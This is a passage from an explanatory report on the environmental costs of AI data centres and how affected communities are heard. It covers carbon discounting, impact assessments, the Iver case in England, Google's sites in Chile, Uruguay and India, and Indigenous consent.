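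Even 0.84 million tonnes is only roughly one part in 45,000 of the world's energy-related emissions, which are about 38 billion tonnes a year. Those 0.84 million tonnes do the same damage wherever the data centre stands, and most of that damage falls on the Global South. *Bridging the Gap* (Luccioni, Pistilli and colleagues, 2025) repeats an earlier paper's question about whether people in the Maldives and flooded parts of Sudan should bear the environmental harm of English-language models when nobody builds comparable ones for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic. AI models now handle many more languages than when that question was first asked, so the contrast is less stark.

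### Water, land, minerals and waste

The other effects are easier to locate but harder to measure. The figures below are order-of-magnitude estimates for the same 300 megawatts.

| Effect | Rough size | Who bears most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Water for cooling | 0.8 billion litres a year, or almost none with air cooling | People, farms and wildlife that share the local supply |
| Water for generating power | 9.5 billion litres a year | People and rivers near the power plants, which may be far away |
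| Land | 75 hectares | Neighbours, and the animals and plants on the site |
| Noise and generator exhaust | Dozens of diesel generators, which run mainly in tests and power cuts | Residents within earshot or downwind |
| Minerals | About 140,000 AI chips, plus copper and other metals for the servers and wiring | Miners and communities near mines, many of them in the Global South or on Indigenous land |
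| Discarded hardware | Most of those chips within about five years | People who live or work near dumps and scrapyards |

The water figures apply US averages for 2023 from a report by Shehabi and colleagues (2024) at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory: a little under 0.4 litres per kilowatt-hour at the data centre and about 4.5 at the power plants. Both averages are poor guides to the effect on a particular place. Generating the electricity would take far less water if it came from wind and solar farms. The water used at the data centre matters little in a wet region but a great deal in a dry one such as Santiago, Chile, where residents have fought Google over a data centre's water. Developers can spare the local supply by cooling the computers with air, but this usually takes more electricity and so increases emissions. The change helps the data centre's neighbours but harms people who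 live elsewhere.

The land figure assumes the same ratio of land to power as at a site in Iver, England, where a developer wants to put 90 megawatts on 22 hectares. What was on the land before matters more than its area. Elton (2026) reported in *A data centre is uniting bugs and bikers to fight big tech* that Google is planning a data centre that would cover an important natural habitat and destroy a speedway ground. Unlike the wildlife, the bikers can write to the council. Exhaust from backup generators is another local burden. When a council near London approved an Amazon data centre with 27 of these generators in October 2026, Amazon agreed to pay £600,000 to offset the air pollution (Udinmwen, 2026, *Amazon gets green light to build huge tech hub near M25*).

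The estimated number of chips is based on the assumptions that 250 of the 300 megawatts reach the computers and that each chip, with its share of the server, uses 1.8 kilowatts. Tracing the metal in the chips back to a mine is much harder, because smelters mix ore from many sources and the company that buys the chips may be unable to name the mines even if it wants to. Discarded servers are no easier to trace. Winsta cites figures for all electronic waste in 2019, when recyclers formally collected only 17.4 per cent and much of the rest went to dumps, incinerators or countries without safe disposal. Data-centre owners probably handle their waste better than households do, since used servers have resale value, but selling them abroad may only move the final disposal to a poorer country.

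### How much future people count

Carbon dioxide emitted this year will still be warming the planet centuries from now. To compare that damage with present benefits, economists use a discount rate, the yearly percentage by which they reduce future costs and benefits. At a rate *r*, damage worth *D* in *t* years counts today as

*D* / (1 + *r*)^*t*.

A million dollars of damage in 100 years counts as about $138,000 today at an annual discount rate of 2 per cent, but only about $1,150 at 7 per cent. Choosing the higher rate leaves people living a century from now almost entirely out of the calculation.

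The social cost of carbon puts this into practice. It is an estimate, in dollars, of all the future harm from one more tonne of carbon dioxide, including harm to health, crops and property. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published estimates at three discount rates. The table applies the EPA's estimates for a tonne emitted in 2020, in 2020 dollars, to the invented data centre.

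| Discount rate | $1 million of damage in 100 years counts today as | EPA price per tonne | Yearly damage, cleaner grid | Yearly damage, dirtier grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $85,000 | $120 | $25 million | $101 million |
| 2.0% | $138,000 | $190 | $40 million | $160 million |
| 1.5% | $226,000 | $340 | $71 million | $286 million |

(The second column holds each rate constant for simplicity; the EPA lets its rates change over time with economic growth.)

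Within this range, the choice of grid changes the damage fourfold, more than the choice of rate does. At the middle rate, each megawatt-hour causes $19 of damage on the cleaner grid and $76 on the dirtier one. The $57 difference is about the wholesale price of a megawatt-hour in many places.

A positive discount rate need not mean that future people matter less. Economists often split the rate into parts with a formula named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

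*r* = δ + η*g*.

Here *g* is the yearly growth in income per person, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. With growth of 1.3 per cent and η at 1.5, the second part, η*g*, is about 2 per cent. It is a reason to discount money, because an extra dollar will do less for a richer descendant than for someone today. The other part, δ, discounts well-being itself merely because it comes later. If δ is 1 per cent, a year of misery a century from now counts for 37 per cent as much as the same misery today.

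Ramsey called this second kind of discounting "ethically indefensible", and it is hard to see why someone's date of birth should affect how much their suffering counts. The usual defence is that without it, a tiny benefit to every later generation could justify almost any sacrifice by the present one. A very small δ, to allow for the chance that humanity dies out, partly solves this problem. Other economists prefer to take the rate from financial markets. They argue that money invested at 5 per cent would grow enormously in a century, so future people might be better off with the investment than with lower emissions. But this compensates them only if somebody sets the money aside and nobody spends it first.

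The growth part is also weak because it assumes that the victims of climate change will be richer than the people who benefit from the data centre, which may not be true of a farmer's grandchildren in Mozambique. In its main values, the EPA also counts a dollar lost by a poor family the same as a dollar lost by a rich one. Both choices make the harm to the Global South look smaller than it is.

The 2023 values no longer guide most federal decisions. In January 2025 President Trump disbanded the interagency group that had set the government's figures and withdrew its estimates, and in May the White House budget office told agencies to stop putting a price on climate damage unless a law plainly requires it. During Trump's first term, agencies had used about $1 to $7 per tonne, because they discounted future damage at 3 and 7 per cent and counted only damage inside the United States. At $7 per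 tonne, the damage from the data centre on the dirtier grid would come to less than $6 million a year, against $160 million at the EPA's middle rate, and most of the difference is damage to people who live abroad or in the future.

### Small queries and large totals

A single question to an AI uses very little energy or water, so its footprint is the wrong thing to worry about. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth et al., 2025), a study from Google, found that the median text prompt to the Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours, about as much as nine seconds of television, and 0.26 millilitres of water. The energy figure includes cooling and idle backup machines, which many earlier estimates left out.

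The invented data centre could answer about 24 billion such prompts a day. In mid-2025 OpenAI reported about 2.5 billion ChatGPT prompts a day, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, put the average at 0.34 watt-hours. At that rate, ChatGPT prompts would use about 0.31 TWh a year, only 15 per cent of what the invented data centre would use. Ordinary questions therefore do not explain why companies want so many data centres. The rest of the industry's demand comes from training new models, making images and video, and running agents that may work on one task for hours. Users may be reassured by how little energy a single prompt takes, but that figure is of little help to a town council assessing a 300-megawatt application.

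AI may also cut emissions elsewhere by making power grids, factories and buildings more efficient. The IEA estimated that if companies widely adopted existing AI applications, the savings in 2035 could equal about 5 per cent of energy-related emissions, several times what data centres would emit. This is the best environmental argument for building data centres. The agency added that nothing yet ensured this adoption, and efficiency can lead people to consume more.

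Some uses of AI raise emissions. Luccioni and colleagues cite press coverage of a single Microsoft contract to expand oil production with AI, which could add emissions equal to up to 640 per cent of the company's carbon removal targets. A fair estimate would count both the uses that raise emissions and those that lower them. This is seldom possible for a particular data centre, because its owner does not have to disclose what customers use it for.

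Companies often publish information that is too general or too late to help with a decision. Most large companies report yearly totals for the whole company without separating AI from other computing. Some list water or electricity use by site, but include a new site only once it has been running. Google's study gives neither the number of prompts nor the energy used in training, and its water figure leaves out water used by power plants. Its carbon figure is also lowered to account for the clean power Google buys. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their energy use for regulators, but not to publish it.

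Missing information can make it hard to estimate who a single data centre affects. In Cape Town, campaigners are appealing against a data centre with a planned electrical capacity of 174 megavolt-amperes (at most 174 megawatts). They say the developer, Equinix, refused to provide even basic planning information (Hegarty, 2026, *Foxglove and housing campaigners appeal against Cape Town hyperscale data centre*). This is only the campaigners' account, but checking it would require the information they say was withheld.

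### How an environmental impact assessment works

A government can make the developer produce such figures by requiring an environmental impact assessment (EIA). The steps are similar in most countries. In England they would run as follows for the invented data centre:

1. **Screening.** The council decides whether the project is likely to have significant environmental effects, given its features, its location and the kind of impact. If the answer is no, there is no EIA. The law requires one automatically for some projects, such as large oil refineries, but not for data centres.
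2. **Scope.** The developer can ask the council which effects to study. If they agree on noise, traffic and wildlife, nobody may ever calculate the 0.21 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.
3. **Report.** The developer pays consultants to describe the site as it is, predict the effects, compare alternatives and propose ways to reduce the harm.
4. **Comment.** The council publishes the report and gives the public at least 30 days to respond. Anyone may write in, including someone in Mozambique, although the notice will appear in an English local newspaper and on the council's website.
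5. **Decision.** The council has to take the report and the comments into account and give reasons. It may still approve a harmful project.

Screening matters most because everything else depends on it. It happens before the public has seen a full study, so officials may rule out significant effects based on the developer's own summary.

A developer can avoid a full assessment in several ways. If the developer split the invented data centre into three applications for 100 megawatts each, an official might consider each too small to matter. English courts do not allow developers to evade the rules like this, but objectors have to show that the parts belong to one project. Regulators may also accept a shorter study, as they did for a data centre planned for TikTok at Pecém, in north-eastern Brazil. Governments can exempt whole categories of projects, as Executive Order 14318 set out to do in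 the United States. Finally, a developer can promise to reduce the harm so that officials find no significant effects left to assess, as happened at Iver.

Developers can reasonably object to assessing everything, because a full environmental impact assessment (EIA) can add a year or more, and large planning applications in England already come with separate studies of noise, wildlife and air quality. An EIA might add little to these studies for the immediate neighbours. It would do more for people further away, because it should consider the effects together and include those on the climate. In 2024 the UK Supreme Court ruled that Surrey County Council should have assessed the emissions from burning the oil from a well, even though others would burn it elsewhere. The emissions from powering a data centre's computers are at least as predictable as those from burning the oil.

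### The Iver data centre

The developer Greystoke wants to build a data centre on a former landfill site in Iver, a Buckinghamshire village just west of London. The site is beside the M25 motorway and in the green belt, a ring of countryside where planning policy restricts building. The government rejected a 147-megawatt version in October 2023. Buckinghamshire Council refused a smaller, 90-megawatt version in June 2024, but the government overruled the council on 9 July 2025, after an appeal and a public inquiry (Ministry of Housing, Communities & Local Government, 2025).

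The government had decided at the screening stage that the project needed no environmental impact assessment. Two campaign groups, Foxglove and Global Action Plan, objected at the inquiry that the data centre would use a lot of water and electricity. Greystoke answered that air would cool the computers and that the company due to take over the site already had a grid connection. The planning inspector accepted this, noting that the grid operator had found no harm to the electricity supply. His answer did not address the emissions from generating the electricity.

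By the same method as before, those emissions come to roughly 63,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, assuming 90 megawatts at 80 per cent load (0.63 TWh a year) on the cleaner grid. At the EPA's middle rate, that is $12 million of damage a year. The government did not include this damage in its final balance. It counted jobs, the need for data centres and the lack of other sites in favour of the project, and only the effect on the landscape against it. It considered the climate only as a benefit, giving "moderate weight" to the solar panels, the heat pumps and the buildings' good environmental rating for helping to limit climate change.

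Officials gave more consideration to local people and animals. The permission required surveys for bats and great crested newts, limited noise, controlled generator exhaust and capped the light spilling onto the River Colne. It also required the operator to study alternatives to the diesel generators within 21 years of opening. The newts had no say in the decision, but officials had at least asked what would happen to them, which nobody had to do for people overseas or in the next century.

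Foxglove and Global Action Plan challenged the approval in court in August 2025. On 19 January 2026 the government conceded that it had made a "serious logical error" (*Government concedes judicial review over “serious logical error” in data centre approval*, Local Government Lawyer, 2026). Officials had decided against an environmental impact assessment partly because Greystoke's documents described measures to reduce the harm, such as joining an industry pact on low-carbon energy. But the permission did not oblige anyone to carry out all of those measures. The government first argued that it could impose them later, when the council approved the detailed design, but accepted that it could not because of a Supreme Court ruling in another case.

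Greystoke fought on, and on 22 January the High Court allowed the case to proceed on every ground, according to *Government admits to “serious error” as permission granted for legal case* (2026) by Leigh Day, the campaigners' law firm. Another firm, Gowling WLG, expected the court to cancel the planning permission and thought the government would then almost certainly refuse the project. Instead, Greystoke accepted in April that a contract with the council would have to make its environmental measures binding, as Foxglove announced in *Government concedes Woodlands data centre case!* (2026).

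The campaigners call this a precedent, and it makes empty promises riskier for other developers. But the victory is narrower than the headline suggests, because the government never admitted that officials had to consider the emissions from running the computers. Neither group announced a court ruling on that point or a new EIA. Residents still face the data centre. Leigh Tugwood, who co-chairs the Iver Heath Residents' Association, said in Global Action Plan's *Landmark data centre case sets precedent for binding environmental protections* (2026) that holding developers to their word "should be the bare minimum".

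Since January 2026, developers in England have been able to ask for a data centre to go through the national system for major roads and power stations instead of the local council, as the planning lawyer Tucker (2026) explains in *Data centres*. Tucker advises them to expect questions about energy and carbon at the screening stage with either system.

The question the Iver case left open may soon return to court. On 27 October 2026 Central Bedfordshire Council approved two data-centre buildings at Houghton Regis, which Amazon is likely to occupy, again without an EIA. Foxglove is preparing a challenge over the greenhouse gas emissions, according to Business Quarter's *Data centre planning faces emissions challenge* (2026). Amazon already has an environmental permit for the site, but the permit covers specified activities and does not settle whether the council should have required an EIA.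 The council stands by its decision.

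## Hearing the communities that host data centres in the Global South

A law firm and two established organisations supported the campaigners at Iver. People who live beside a planned data centre in a poorer country often have less help, and they may face Google, whose parent company is worth several times Chile's annual GDP.

Latin America and the Caribbean have unusually detailed rules on what governments owe these residents. The Escazú Agreement, a treaty that took effect in 2021, gives people three "access rights" in environmental matters: to get information, to take part in decisions and to go to court. Uruguay ratified it in 2019 and Chile joined in 2022. A committee reviews how countries comply but cannot overrule a government, so in practice the rights depend on national officials and judges.

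### What the three rights require

Under the agreement, an authority that refuses a request for environmental information has to rely on an exception already in the law, read it narrowly and justify the refusal. It is harder to decide when authorities should publish information that nobody has requested. Developers want to wait until they have bought the land, because an early announcement raises its price. Residents benefit most if they get the information earlier, while the developer can still change the site or the cooling system. One compromise would be to publish the expected water and power demand as soon as a developer asks a utility for supply, but withhold the company's name, which neighbours need less urgently.

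Authorities must also provide a non-technical summary and help people whose first language is not an official one. This costs little compared with the project. But the developer's consultants usually write the summary and can leave out awkward findings, so residents also need the full file.

The right to participate applies from the early stages of a decision. As in England, officials must consider the comments and give reasons for their decision, but may approve the project anyway. Countries can open a comment period automatically or only when residents ask for one. Waiting for a request spares officials from running consultations that nobody joins, but it works only if residents hear about the project in time to ask.

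Comments on a groundwater model carry little weight unless someone qualified has checked it, and the agreement doesn't specify who should pay for the check. If the state pays, the experts are independent of the company but depend on a government that may want the project. A levy on developers would avoid this if a university or another independent body chose the experts. A 0.1 per cent levy on a $200 million data centre would raise $200,000. Opponents' experts can be partisan too, which is a reason to publish both sides' calculations.

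The agreement calls for broad rights to sue but lets each country set the details. A narrow rule, which lets only people directly harmed by the project sue, keeps competitors and distant campaigners from holding up construction. A broad rule helps when the neighbours are too poor or frightened to sue, or have settled with the company.

### The permit for Google's data centre in Cerrillos

In July 2019 Google's Chilean subsidiary, Dataluna, applied to build a $200 million data centre in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago. It used the shorter of Chile's two procedures, in which the developer declares that the project will have no significant environmental effects and does not prepare a full impact study. The public may get 20 days to comment, but only if at least ten directly affected people or two organisations ask within ten working days of the official notice.

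Claudia Fuentes Lizama, a Cerrillos resident, requested a citizen participation process on behalf of 377 people. She filed the request on Monday 19 August, one working day after the deadline. The environmental assessment service rejected it as late, according to Diario Oficial's *Notifica resolución que resuelve proceso de participación ciudadana* (2019), so the residents lost their formal chance to comment before the permit.

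Google planned to cool the servers with up to 169 litres of groundwater per second from three wells. At that rate, the wells would take 14.6 million litres a day from an aquifer where the water authority had restricted new extraction since 2005. TIME reported that this was more than 14 times what Google's existing data centre in Santiago used, although the comparison is between a permitted maximum and actual use.

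Some of the figures circulated against the project were wrong. *Los centros de datos como centros de conflictos* (García Domínguez, 2025) repeats a claim that the data centre would use as much water in 24 hours as the district's 80,000 inhabitants use at home in a year. But the projected 14.6 million litres a day is about 180 litres per inhabitant, which is closer to what they use in a day. The correct comparison was alarming enough for a city in a long drought, and an independent expert could have supplied it.

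The water authority's own advice changed within a week. The environmental court for the region, the Segundo Tribunal Ambiental (2024), later set out the sequence:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 January 2020 | The water authority finds that Google has not shown it can do without a full study, and that a predicted 60-centimetre fall in the water level could be a significant harm |
| 4 February | The environmental assessment service asks the authority to clarify its view |
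| 7 February | The authority answers that the project would apparently make no difference, because earlier owners seem to have been using the same water rights already |
| 24 February | Regional officials approve the project |

The authority inferred the earlier use from nonpayment of the fee due on unused rights. It admitted that it would need field measurements to complete the analysis, and called the company's information deficient. An open comment period might have revealed these weaknesses before the approval. Instead, the residents had to raise them in court.

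### The vote and the lawsuit

Residents formed a campaign group, Mosacat, which got the data centre onto the ballot in a local, non-binding vote. The largest share of voters opposed the project. Tania Rodríguez, one of the group's founders, told TIME that the vote "marked the turning point in negotiations with the company". After several meetings, Google agreed to cool the servers with air. Google said only that its projects take local conditions into account, so we have only the campaigners' word that the vote influenced its decision. But even a non-binding vote could matter, because it showed the company how unpopular the plan was.

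The municipality and a group of residents had meanwhile sued. In June 2022 the assessment service ruled that the switch to air cooling needed no new assessment, and the municipality and thirteen residents dropped their claims, leaving Fuentes Lizama as the only claimant. Her lawyer filed papers to withdraw from the case, and only the lawyers for the assessment service and Google's subsidiary spoke at the hearing. The subsidiary argued that she had no right to sue, partly because she had moved to another district.

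The Segundo Tribunal Ambiental rejected that argument in February 2024. In Chile, a claimant must be someone whom the decision may affect; wanting officials to obey the law is not enough. The court held that Fuentes Lizama met this test because she lived in Cerrillos when she first challenged the permit, and because the constitutional right to an unpolluted environment is collective as well as individual. Under a stricter rule, the case would probably have ended there, without the court answering the water question.

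The judges partly annulled the permit. They acknowledged that no law at the time required the assessment to consider climate change, but reasoned that officials should have considered the worst case for such a vulnerable aquifer. Google could not build until officials had redone that part of the assessment. The case still mattered despite the planned switch to air cooling, because the assessment service's 2022 ruling had not changed the permit, which still allowed groundwater use.

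The court ruled more than three years after the lawsuit was filed. It had declined to suspend the permit in the meantime because it saw no imminent and irreparable harm. If Google had built quickly, the data centre would have been finished before the judgment.

### How the project came back

Google gave up the original design in September 2024 and said it would start again with air cooling. La Batalla, a local news outlet, reported that the mayor, Lorena Facuse, opposed the new version as well.

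A new assessment would have given residents another chance to ask for a comment period, but the government instead relaxed the rules on which data centres need one. Until January 2026, a data centre needed an environmental assessment if it stored more than 80 tonnes of diesel or had a power line above 23 kilovolts. A decree then raised the diesel limit to 1,000 tonnes and exempted power lines of up to two kilometres (Roa Núñez, 2026, *Solicitan a CIDH pedir explicaciones a Chile por cambiar regulaciones*). The original plan for Cerrillos involved more than 870 tonnes of diesel, eleven times the old limit but within the new one.

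The old rule was a poor way of choosing which data centres to assess. It depended on diesel and power lines, so a data centre could use enormous amounts of water without triggering an assessment. A government could reasonably have replaced it with limits on water and electricity use, but the decree only made the existing test easier to pass.

Google revived the project in June 2026 simply by asking the assessment service to confirm that no assessment was necessary. In August, six organisations and lawyers, including Mosacat, complained to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights that officials decide such requests using only the company's information, without public participation, and that only the company can challenge the decision. The commission can ask Chile for an explanation but cannot stop the data centre. Mosacat and the environmental group OLCA also asked the assessment service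 not to exempt the project, according to El Ciudadano's *OLCA und Mosacat fordern Umweltbewertung für Googles geplantes Rechenzentrum in Cerrillos* (2026).

The service decided in October that Google did not need an assessment (BioBioChile, *SEA resuelve que Google no debe pasar por evaluación ambiental*, 2026). One reason was that the 44 diesel engines would serve only as backup, according to OhMyGeek!'s *Google evita la evaluación ambiental de su nuevo data center en Cerrillos* (2026). In November the campaigners took their concerns about noise, heat and diesel leaks into the aquifer to a committee of the regional council (El Ciudadano, *Organizaciones denunciaron impactos que tendría data center de Google en Cerrillos*, 2026).

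The residents of Cerrillos have therefore won most of what they wanted on water, because the servers will not draw on the aquifer if Google keeps to air cooling. But the groups that found the faults in the first design no longer have a formal way to question the second, including the extra electricity that air cooling usually takes.

Residents had also tried to influence the rules. In January 2024 campaigners from Quilicura, the Santiago district with Google's existing data centre, met technical experts and municipal representatives to discuss how Chile should govern data centres. Their proposals for the national data-centre plan, which García Domínguez lists, included monthly public figures on each site's water, energy and emissions and a law requiring a full impact study for every data centre, but two years later the government moved in the opposite direction.

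### The water figures in Canelones

In 2020, Google announced a data centre for Canelones, in southern Uruguay. A court ordered the environment ministry to publish data on the data centre's water use, but the ministry appealed, arguing that the information was a trade secret, according to BNamericas' *Google's Uruguay datacenter plans running into water trouble*. The Guardian (2023) reported that Daniel Pena, a researcher at the University of the Republic in Montevideo, had obtained the figures through legal action. The data centre would use 7.6 million litres of water a day, as much as 55,000 people use at home. Pena said the water would come from the public drinking-water system.

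Google already publishes water figures for each of its data centres, as the investigative journalists' network GIJN notes. A competitor might learn something about a site's size and efficiency from these figures, but a trade secret that the company will reveal once the site is running cannot be very valuable. Withholding the figures until then mainly hides them from residents while they could still change the plan.

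The disclosure came during Uruguay's worst drought in 75 years, and Google changed the design. BNamericas' *Google starts construction of US$850mn Uruguay datacenter* reports that the ministry forced the change by refusing to license water cooling, but the environment minister said at the time that Google had withdrawn the project to prepare "a new, much smaller" one (BNamericas' *Google reportedly reformulating Uruguay datacenter plans*). The redesigned data centre is air-cooled but still the largest in the country. At full capacity it will use 560 gigawatt-hours a year, about 5 per cent of Uruguay's electricity demand.

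Access to the water figures left other questions open, including air pollution. Pulitzer Center's *Google's Neighbors* (2026) reports what the news outlet Amenaza Roboto found when it reviewed the whole permit file for the new design. If all 27 diesel generators ran at once in a power cut, nitrogen dioxide, a gas that irritates the lungs, could reach about 17 times the legal limit. Cleaner generators would cut those emissions by 90 per cent, but the company's consultants rejected them, mainly because they would cost an extra $16.3 million, about 2 per cent of the $850 million project.

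Public participation achieved something. The consultants had not estimated the project's carbon emissions, but the ministry did after members of the public asked during the comment period. Its estimate was about 25,000 tonnes a year for the initial electricity supply of 420 gigawatt-hours. The figure is low because Uruguay's grid is very clean. The ministry also made the company plan to reduce generator emissions once pollution reached a much lower level than the company had proposed.

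But officials left several important matters until after construction, including the detailed emergency plan and the technical data for the generators. The consultants never modelled a power cut as long as the longest on record in the area, which lasted 65 hours. By May 2026 the building was almost finished, so residents have little leverage over these decisions. If the ministry had required the missing documents before granting the permit, the company would have had a reason to supply them quickly.

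The journalists used an AI assistant to search the hundreds of pages, then checked its findings against the originals. Of its 64 statements, 62 were exact and two contained small errors. Such tools may make scrutiny cheaper for communities that cannot hire consultants, if they can obtain the file and someone checks the output. The ministry's staff had about six months to deal with the file.

### No public hearing in Visakhapatnam

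Google announced a much larger project in India in October 2025. It plans to spend about $15 billion over five years on data centres around Visakhapatnam, a port city in the south-eastern state of Andhra Pradesh. India is not a party to the Escazú Agreement, and its national rules give residents a different mix of rights.

A large data centre in India needs an environmental clearance, but officials treat it as a building project. The 2006 national rules on impact assessment exempt building projects from the public consultation that most large mines and power plants need. The exemption also removes the developer's legal duty to provide a summary of the assessment in the local language, which in Visakhapatnam is Telugu, because that duty applies only where a hearing is compulsory.

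Residents can still appeal against a clearance to the National Green Tribunal, a specialised environmental court, normally within 30 days. But they have had no earlier chance to comment, so they must quickly find grounds for an appeal in technical documents. Farmers at Tarluvada, one of the proposed sites, protested in 2025 against the acquisition of their land. Owners can contest the terms under land law, but that law is less useful to a neighbour who has no land to sell and is worried about the water supply.

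The exemption makes sense for an ordinary office block, whose effects rarely reach far beyond the street, but a data centre that draws as much power as a city is more like the factories and power plants for which Indian law requires a hearing.

### The host governments' case

Governments that court data centres have a serious argument, because they need investment, tax revenue and skilled jobs, and rich countries built their own industries without consulting every neighbour. In surveys, people in the Global South are often more hopeful about AI than people in Europe or the United States. An elected government may also fairly put the national interest ahead of one district's objections, since any project will have some local opponents.

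Chile aims to become a regional centre for AI. Ignacio Larraín, vice-president of the Chilean data-centre association, argues that the country is well placed to do so, with advantages including good digital connections, skilled professionals and plentiful energy (Ferrada, 2026, *Los «cerebros» de la IA*). In *A new data center in Latin America*, López makes Google's case for a data centre in Canelones by saying that the company's first in the region, in Quilicura, improved users' connections and the performance of its services.

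The recorded benefits are small relative to the sums invested. The Canelones data centre will provide about 50 permanent jobs, or one for every $17 million invested. Construction employs more people, but only for a few years. In Andhra Pradesh, the state government projected that Google's investment would support about 188,000 jobs a year. That figure includes indirect jobs across the economy, so it is not comparable with the 50 in Canelones. Nobody can check it until the data centres are running. The state has also offered incentives worth a reported 220 billion rupees (about $2.5 billion), which will reduce the treasury's gains.

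Quilicura has a longer record, since Google's data centre there opened in 2015. Rodrigo Vallejos, a local campaigner quoted by García Domínguez, says the district has received no environmental or social benefit from its data centres. Google points to better service for users, most of whom live elsewhere. Both may be right, because people across the country benefit from faster connections, but the data centres draw their water from one area.

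Domestic computing capacity is a better reason to host a data centre than jobs, but hosting one does not guarantee that capacity. Google decides who uses its computers in Canelones, and they can serve customers anywhere in the world. A government that wants capacity for its own universities and companies would have to negotiate for it, for example by granting a tax break only if the company reserves computing time for them. Residents could usefully take part in that negotiation, since they may prefer cheaper electricity or a new water main to computing time.

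The fear that investors will go elsewhere is harder to assess. Google stayed in Canelones when it could no longer use drinking water there. It also returned to Cerrillos after losing in court, but only once Chile had relaxed its rules, as a government worried about competition would expect. Johor, a Malaysian state next to Singapore, turned down almost a third of data-centre applications during part of 2024 to protect water and power supplies, and the industry there kept growing rapidly. But few places have a neighbour as rich and short of land as Singapore, so a poorer or more remote region may be less able to refuse data centres without losing investment.

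The two Google cases also give some idea of how long a hearing takes. In Uruguay, a full impact study with public comments and four rounds of questions from the ministry took about seven months from submission to approval. In Chile, the shorter declaration for Cerrillos had no comment period and also took about seven months. The lawsuit that followed lasted more than three years.

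## Obtaining the consent of Indigenous peoples

People living near Google's data centres in Chile and Uruguay could ask officials to listen to them, but not to delay the projects until they agreed. Indigenous peoples have a stronger claim in international law. A government that plans a project affecting their territory must consult them through their own institutions and try to obtain their free, prior and informed consent (FPIC). Governments and Indigenous organisations have argued for decades about what should happen if a people refuses consent.

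### Where the right comes from

The older of the two main texts is Convention 169 of the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency. It dates from 1989 and binds the roughly two dozen countries that have ratified it, including Brazil and Chile but not the United States or Canada. Their governments must consult Indigenous peoples in good faith, "with the objective of achieving agreement or consent", when considering laws or administrative decisions that may affect those peoples directly. The duty can therefore apply to a data-centre permit, which is an administrative decision, and to a law that loosens the permit rules.

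The UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples in 2007 by 144 votes to 4, and the four opponents (Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) later endorsed it. Under the Declaration, states should consult Indigenous peoples "in order to obtain" their consent before approving any project that affects their lands or resources. It is stricter about two serious harms, forbidding governments to relocate a people or store hazardous materials on its land without consent. The Declaration is not a treaty, so its force in court depends largely on national law.

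### Whether a people can refuse

Governments usually read both texts as a duty to seek agreement. The wording gives them some support, because a state can consult "in order to obtain" consent and, despite an honest effort, not obtain it. The ILO's supervisory bodies have also said that Convention 169 does not give Indigenous peoples a veto. Governments also have a practical concern, that a single community should not be able to block a power line that millions of people need.

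Indigenous organisations argue that consent requires the right to refuse. If officials can approve a project regardless of what they hear in consultation, they have little reason to change it, and the developer only has to attend the meetings. Many of these peoples also governed the land before the state existed, so in their view it never belonged entirely to the state.

International bodies have mostly taken a position between these two. James Anaya, then the UN's special rapporteur on Indigenous rights, wrote in 2009 that the Declaration gives no general veto, but that a project with a significant, direct impact on a people's life or territory should presumptively not go ahead without its consent. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights had gone further in 2007, holding in a case brought by the Saramaka people of Suriname that the state must obtain a people's consent, as well as consult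 it, for large projects with a major impact on its territory. On this approach, a people could refuse a project only if the project would seriously harm them.

It seems fair to require consent only when the harm would be serious, but somebody has to judge how serious it would be before anyone knows whether consent is required. If an agency that wants the investment makes that judgment, and its evidence is a short study by the developer's consultants, it will seldom find the harm serious enough. The approach therefore depends on a thorough study before the consultation starts.

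Another objection is that seeking consent only from Indigenous peoples is unfair to other neighbours. A fishing village beside the same data centre may be just as poor and depend on the same aquifer, yet get only a comment period. The usual justification is that Indigenous peoples had their own governments and territories first, many never gave them up, and as permanent minorities they cannot protect themselves by voting. This explains why a people should answer collectively, through its own institutions, but not why the village should get so little say. The obvious remedy is to give the village a better hearing. Convention 169 already extends beyond Indigenous peoples to "tribal peoples", which Brazil interprets to include quilombola communities, descended largely from people who escaped slavery.

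### How to ask for consent

Officials need to know which peoples the project affects and who speaks for them. Under Convention 169, whether a group considers itself Indigenous is a fundamental criterion for deciding whether the Convention covers it, and its rights apply even before the state has finished demarcating its land. Each people chooses its own representatives, which may be an assembly, elders, an elected chief or several bodies at once. Warning signs include a list of affected communities that covers only officially recognised reserves, and a representative association that nobody had heard of before the developer arrived.

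Many Indigenous peoples in Brazil have written consultation protocols, as the Wajãpi of the eastern Amazon did in 2014. A protocol states whom outsiders should approach, in which language, how to arrange the meetings and how the people reach a decision. Where there is no protocol, officials should agree on a procedure with the people before discussing the project. Officials who instead invite everyone to a single evening presentation by the company have skipped this step, however many people attend.

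The people then need a hydrologist, a lawyer and perhaps an accountant who do not work for the developer. The state or the developer can pay for them through a fund that the people control. The funding must continue even if the people refuse the project, because otherwise it would in effect pay them to consent. Some advice can be prepared before any developer makes contact. Te Kāhui Raraunga, a Māori-led organisation in New Zealand, has written material for tribal leaders on the effects of hyperscale data centres and what to consider before signing an agreement, according to the environmental news site Mongabay.

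Disclosure should cover the source of water in a drought year, the expected and maximum demand, the generators, the power lines and any later phases. It has to be in a language and form that people can use. If the figures change after the meetings, people may have made their decision about a different project. Non-disclosure agreements are particularly damaging because a chief who has signed one cannot report back to the assembly that has to decide.

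An Indigenous people may need several assemblies to reach a decision, with time in between for families to talk. They can agree on a deadline with officials, but for their consent to be prior, nothing irreversible can happen before then. Once officials have issued the permit or contractors have cleared the land, it is too late for prior consent, even if the meetings are unhurried.

An Indigenous people may consent, refuse, or consent on certain conditions. The institution that decides for them should sign a record of what it decided, how it decided and who dissented. If officials override a refusal, they should publish reasons that a court can examine. Minutes that record "concerns noted" but no decision show that nobody really asked for one. Officials can also fail by responding to every refusal with another round of consultation until people are too tired to attend.

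After a people consents, someone must be able to check that the operator is keeping its promises, and to order repairs or a shutdown if it is not. It is harder to decide whether the people may also withdraw its consent. No bank would finance a data centre that its neighbours could close at will, but consent based on false water figures is not informed consent. One reasonable rule would let a people withdraw freely until construction of each phase begins, and afterwards only if the operator breaks its promises or a serious new fact emerges. This rule protects the people only if someone other than the operator also measures the wells, because otherwise nobody else will learn of a breach.

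### The TikTok data centre at Pecém

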